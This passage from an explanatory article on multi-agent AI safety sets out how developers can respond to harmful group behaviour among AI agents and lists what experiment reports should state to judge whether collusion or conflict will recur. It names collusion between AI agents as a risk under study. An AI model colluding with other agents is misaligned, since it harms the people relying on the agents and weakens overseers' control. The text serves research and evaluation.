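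What developers should do about harmful group behaviour depends on its cause. If the behaviour is confined to an early stage of training, they can keep agents isolated during that stage and test whether the stage has passed. If it arises when agents meet, they need to test each new connection between groups. If it is an equilibrium, waiting will not help, and better learners may find the harmful strategy sooner. When nobody can establish the cause and the possible harm is severe, it is sensible to change both the incentives and the contact between agents, even though one change may prove unnecessary.

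### What a report should state

A list of risks such as collusion and conflict does not explain what produces them. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that researchers should specify which interaction rules, available information and mix of agents are sufficient to produce a behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants companies to keep systematic logs of real incidents and investigate how the agents' motives arose from training and deployment.

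For an experiment, readers need the following information to judge whether the behaviour is likely to recur:

- **The game.** State the payoffs the agents received or the goal they were given, the horizon, and what each agent could see, remember and send to others.
- **The agents.** Give the model versions, prompts and any known multi-agent training. Say whether weights changed during the experiment, under which learning rule and settings, and what carried over between tasks.
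- **The claim.** Name the equilibrium and the tolerance, or say that the result only describes what happened during the test.
- **The time course.** Report behaviour at several points, the worst harm along the way, and whether the behaviour was still changing at the end.
- **Deviations.** Give the largest gain found for an agent that changed its strategy alone, and how much computation went into the search.
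- **Controls.** Show what happened when the payoffs, the wording, the partners or the contact between agents changed, including the cases in which nothing happened.
- **Messages and actions.** Report them separately, so that readers can tell an unfulfilled plan from successful collusion.
- **Replication.** Count independent training runs or groups, not individual agents within them, and list all the settings tried.
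- **Deployment.** Say which of these conditions will hold in real use, for how many interactions, and what observation would show that the prediction was wrong.
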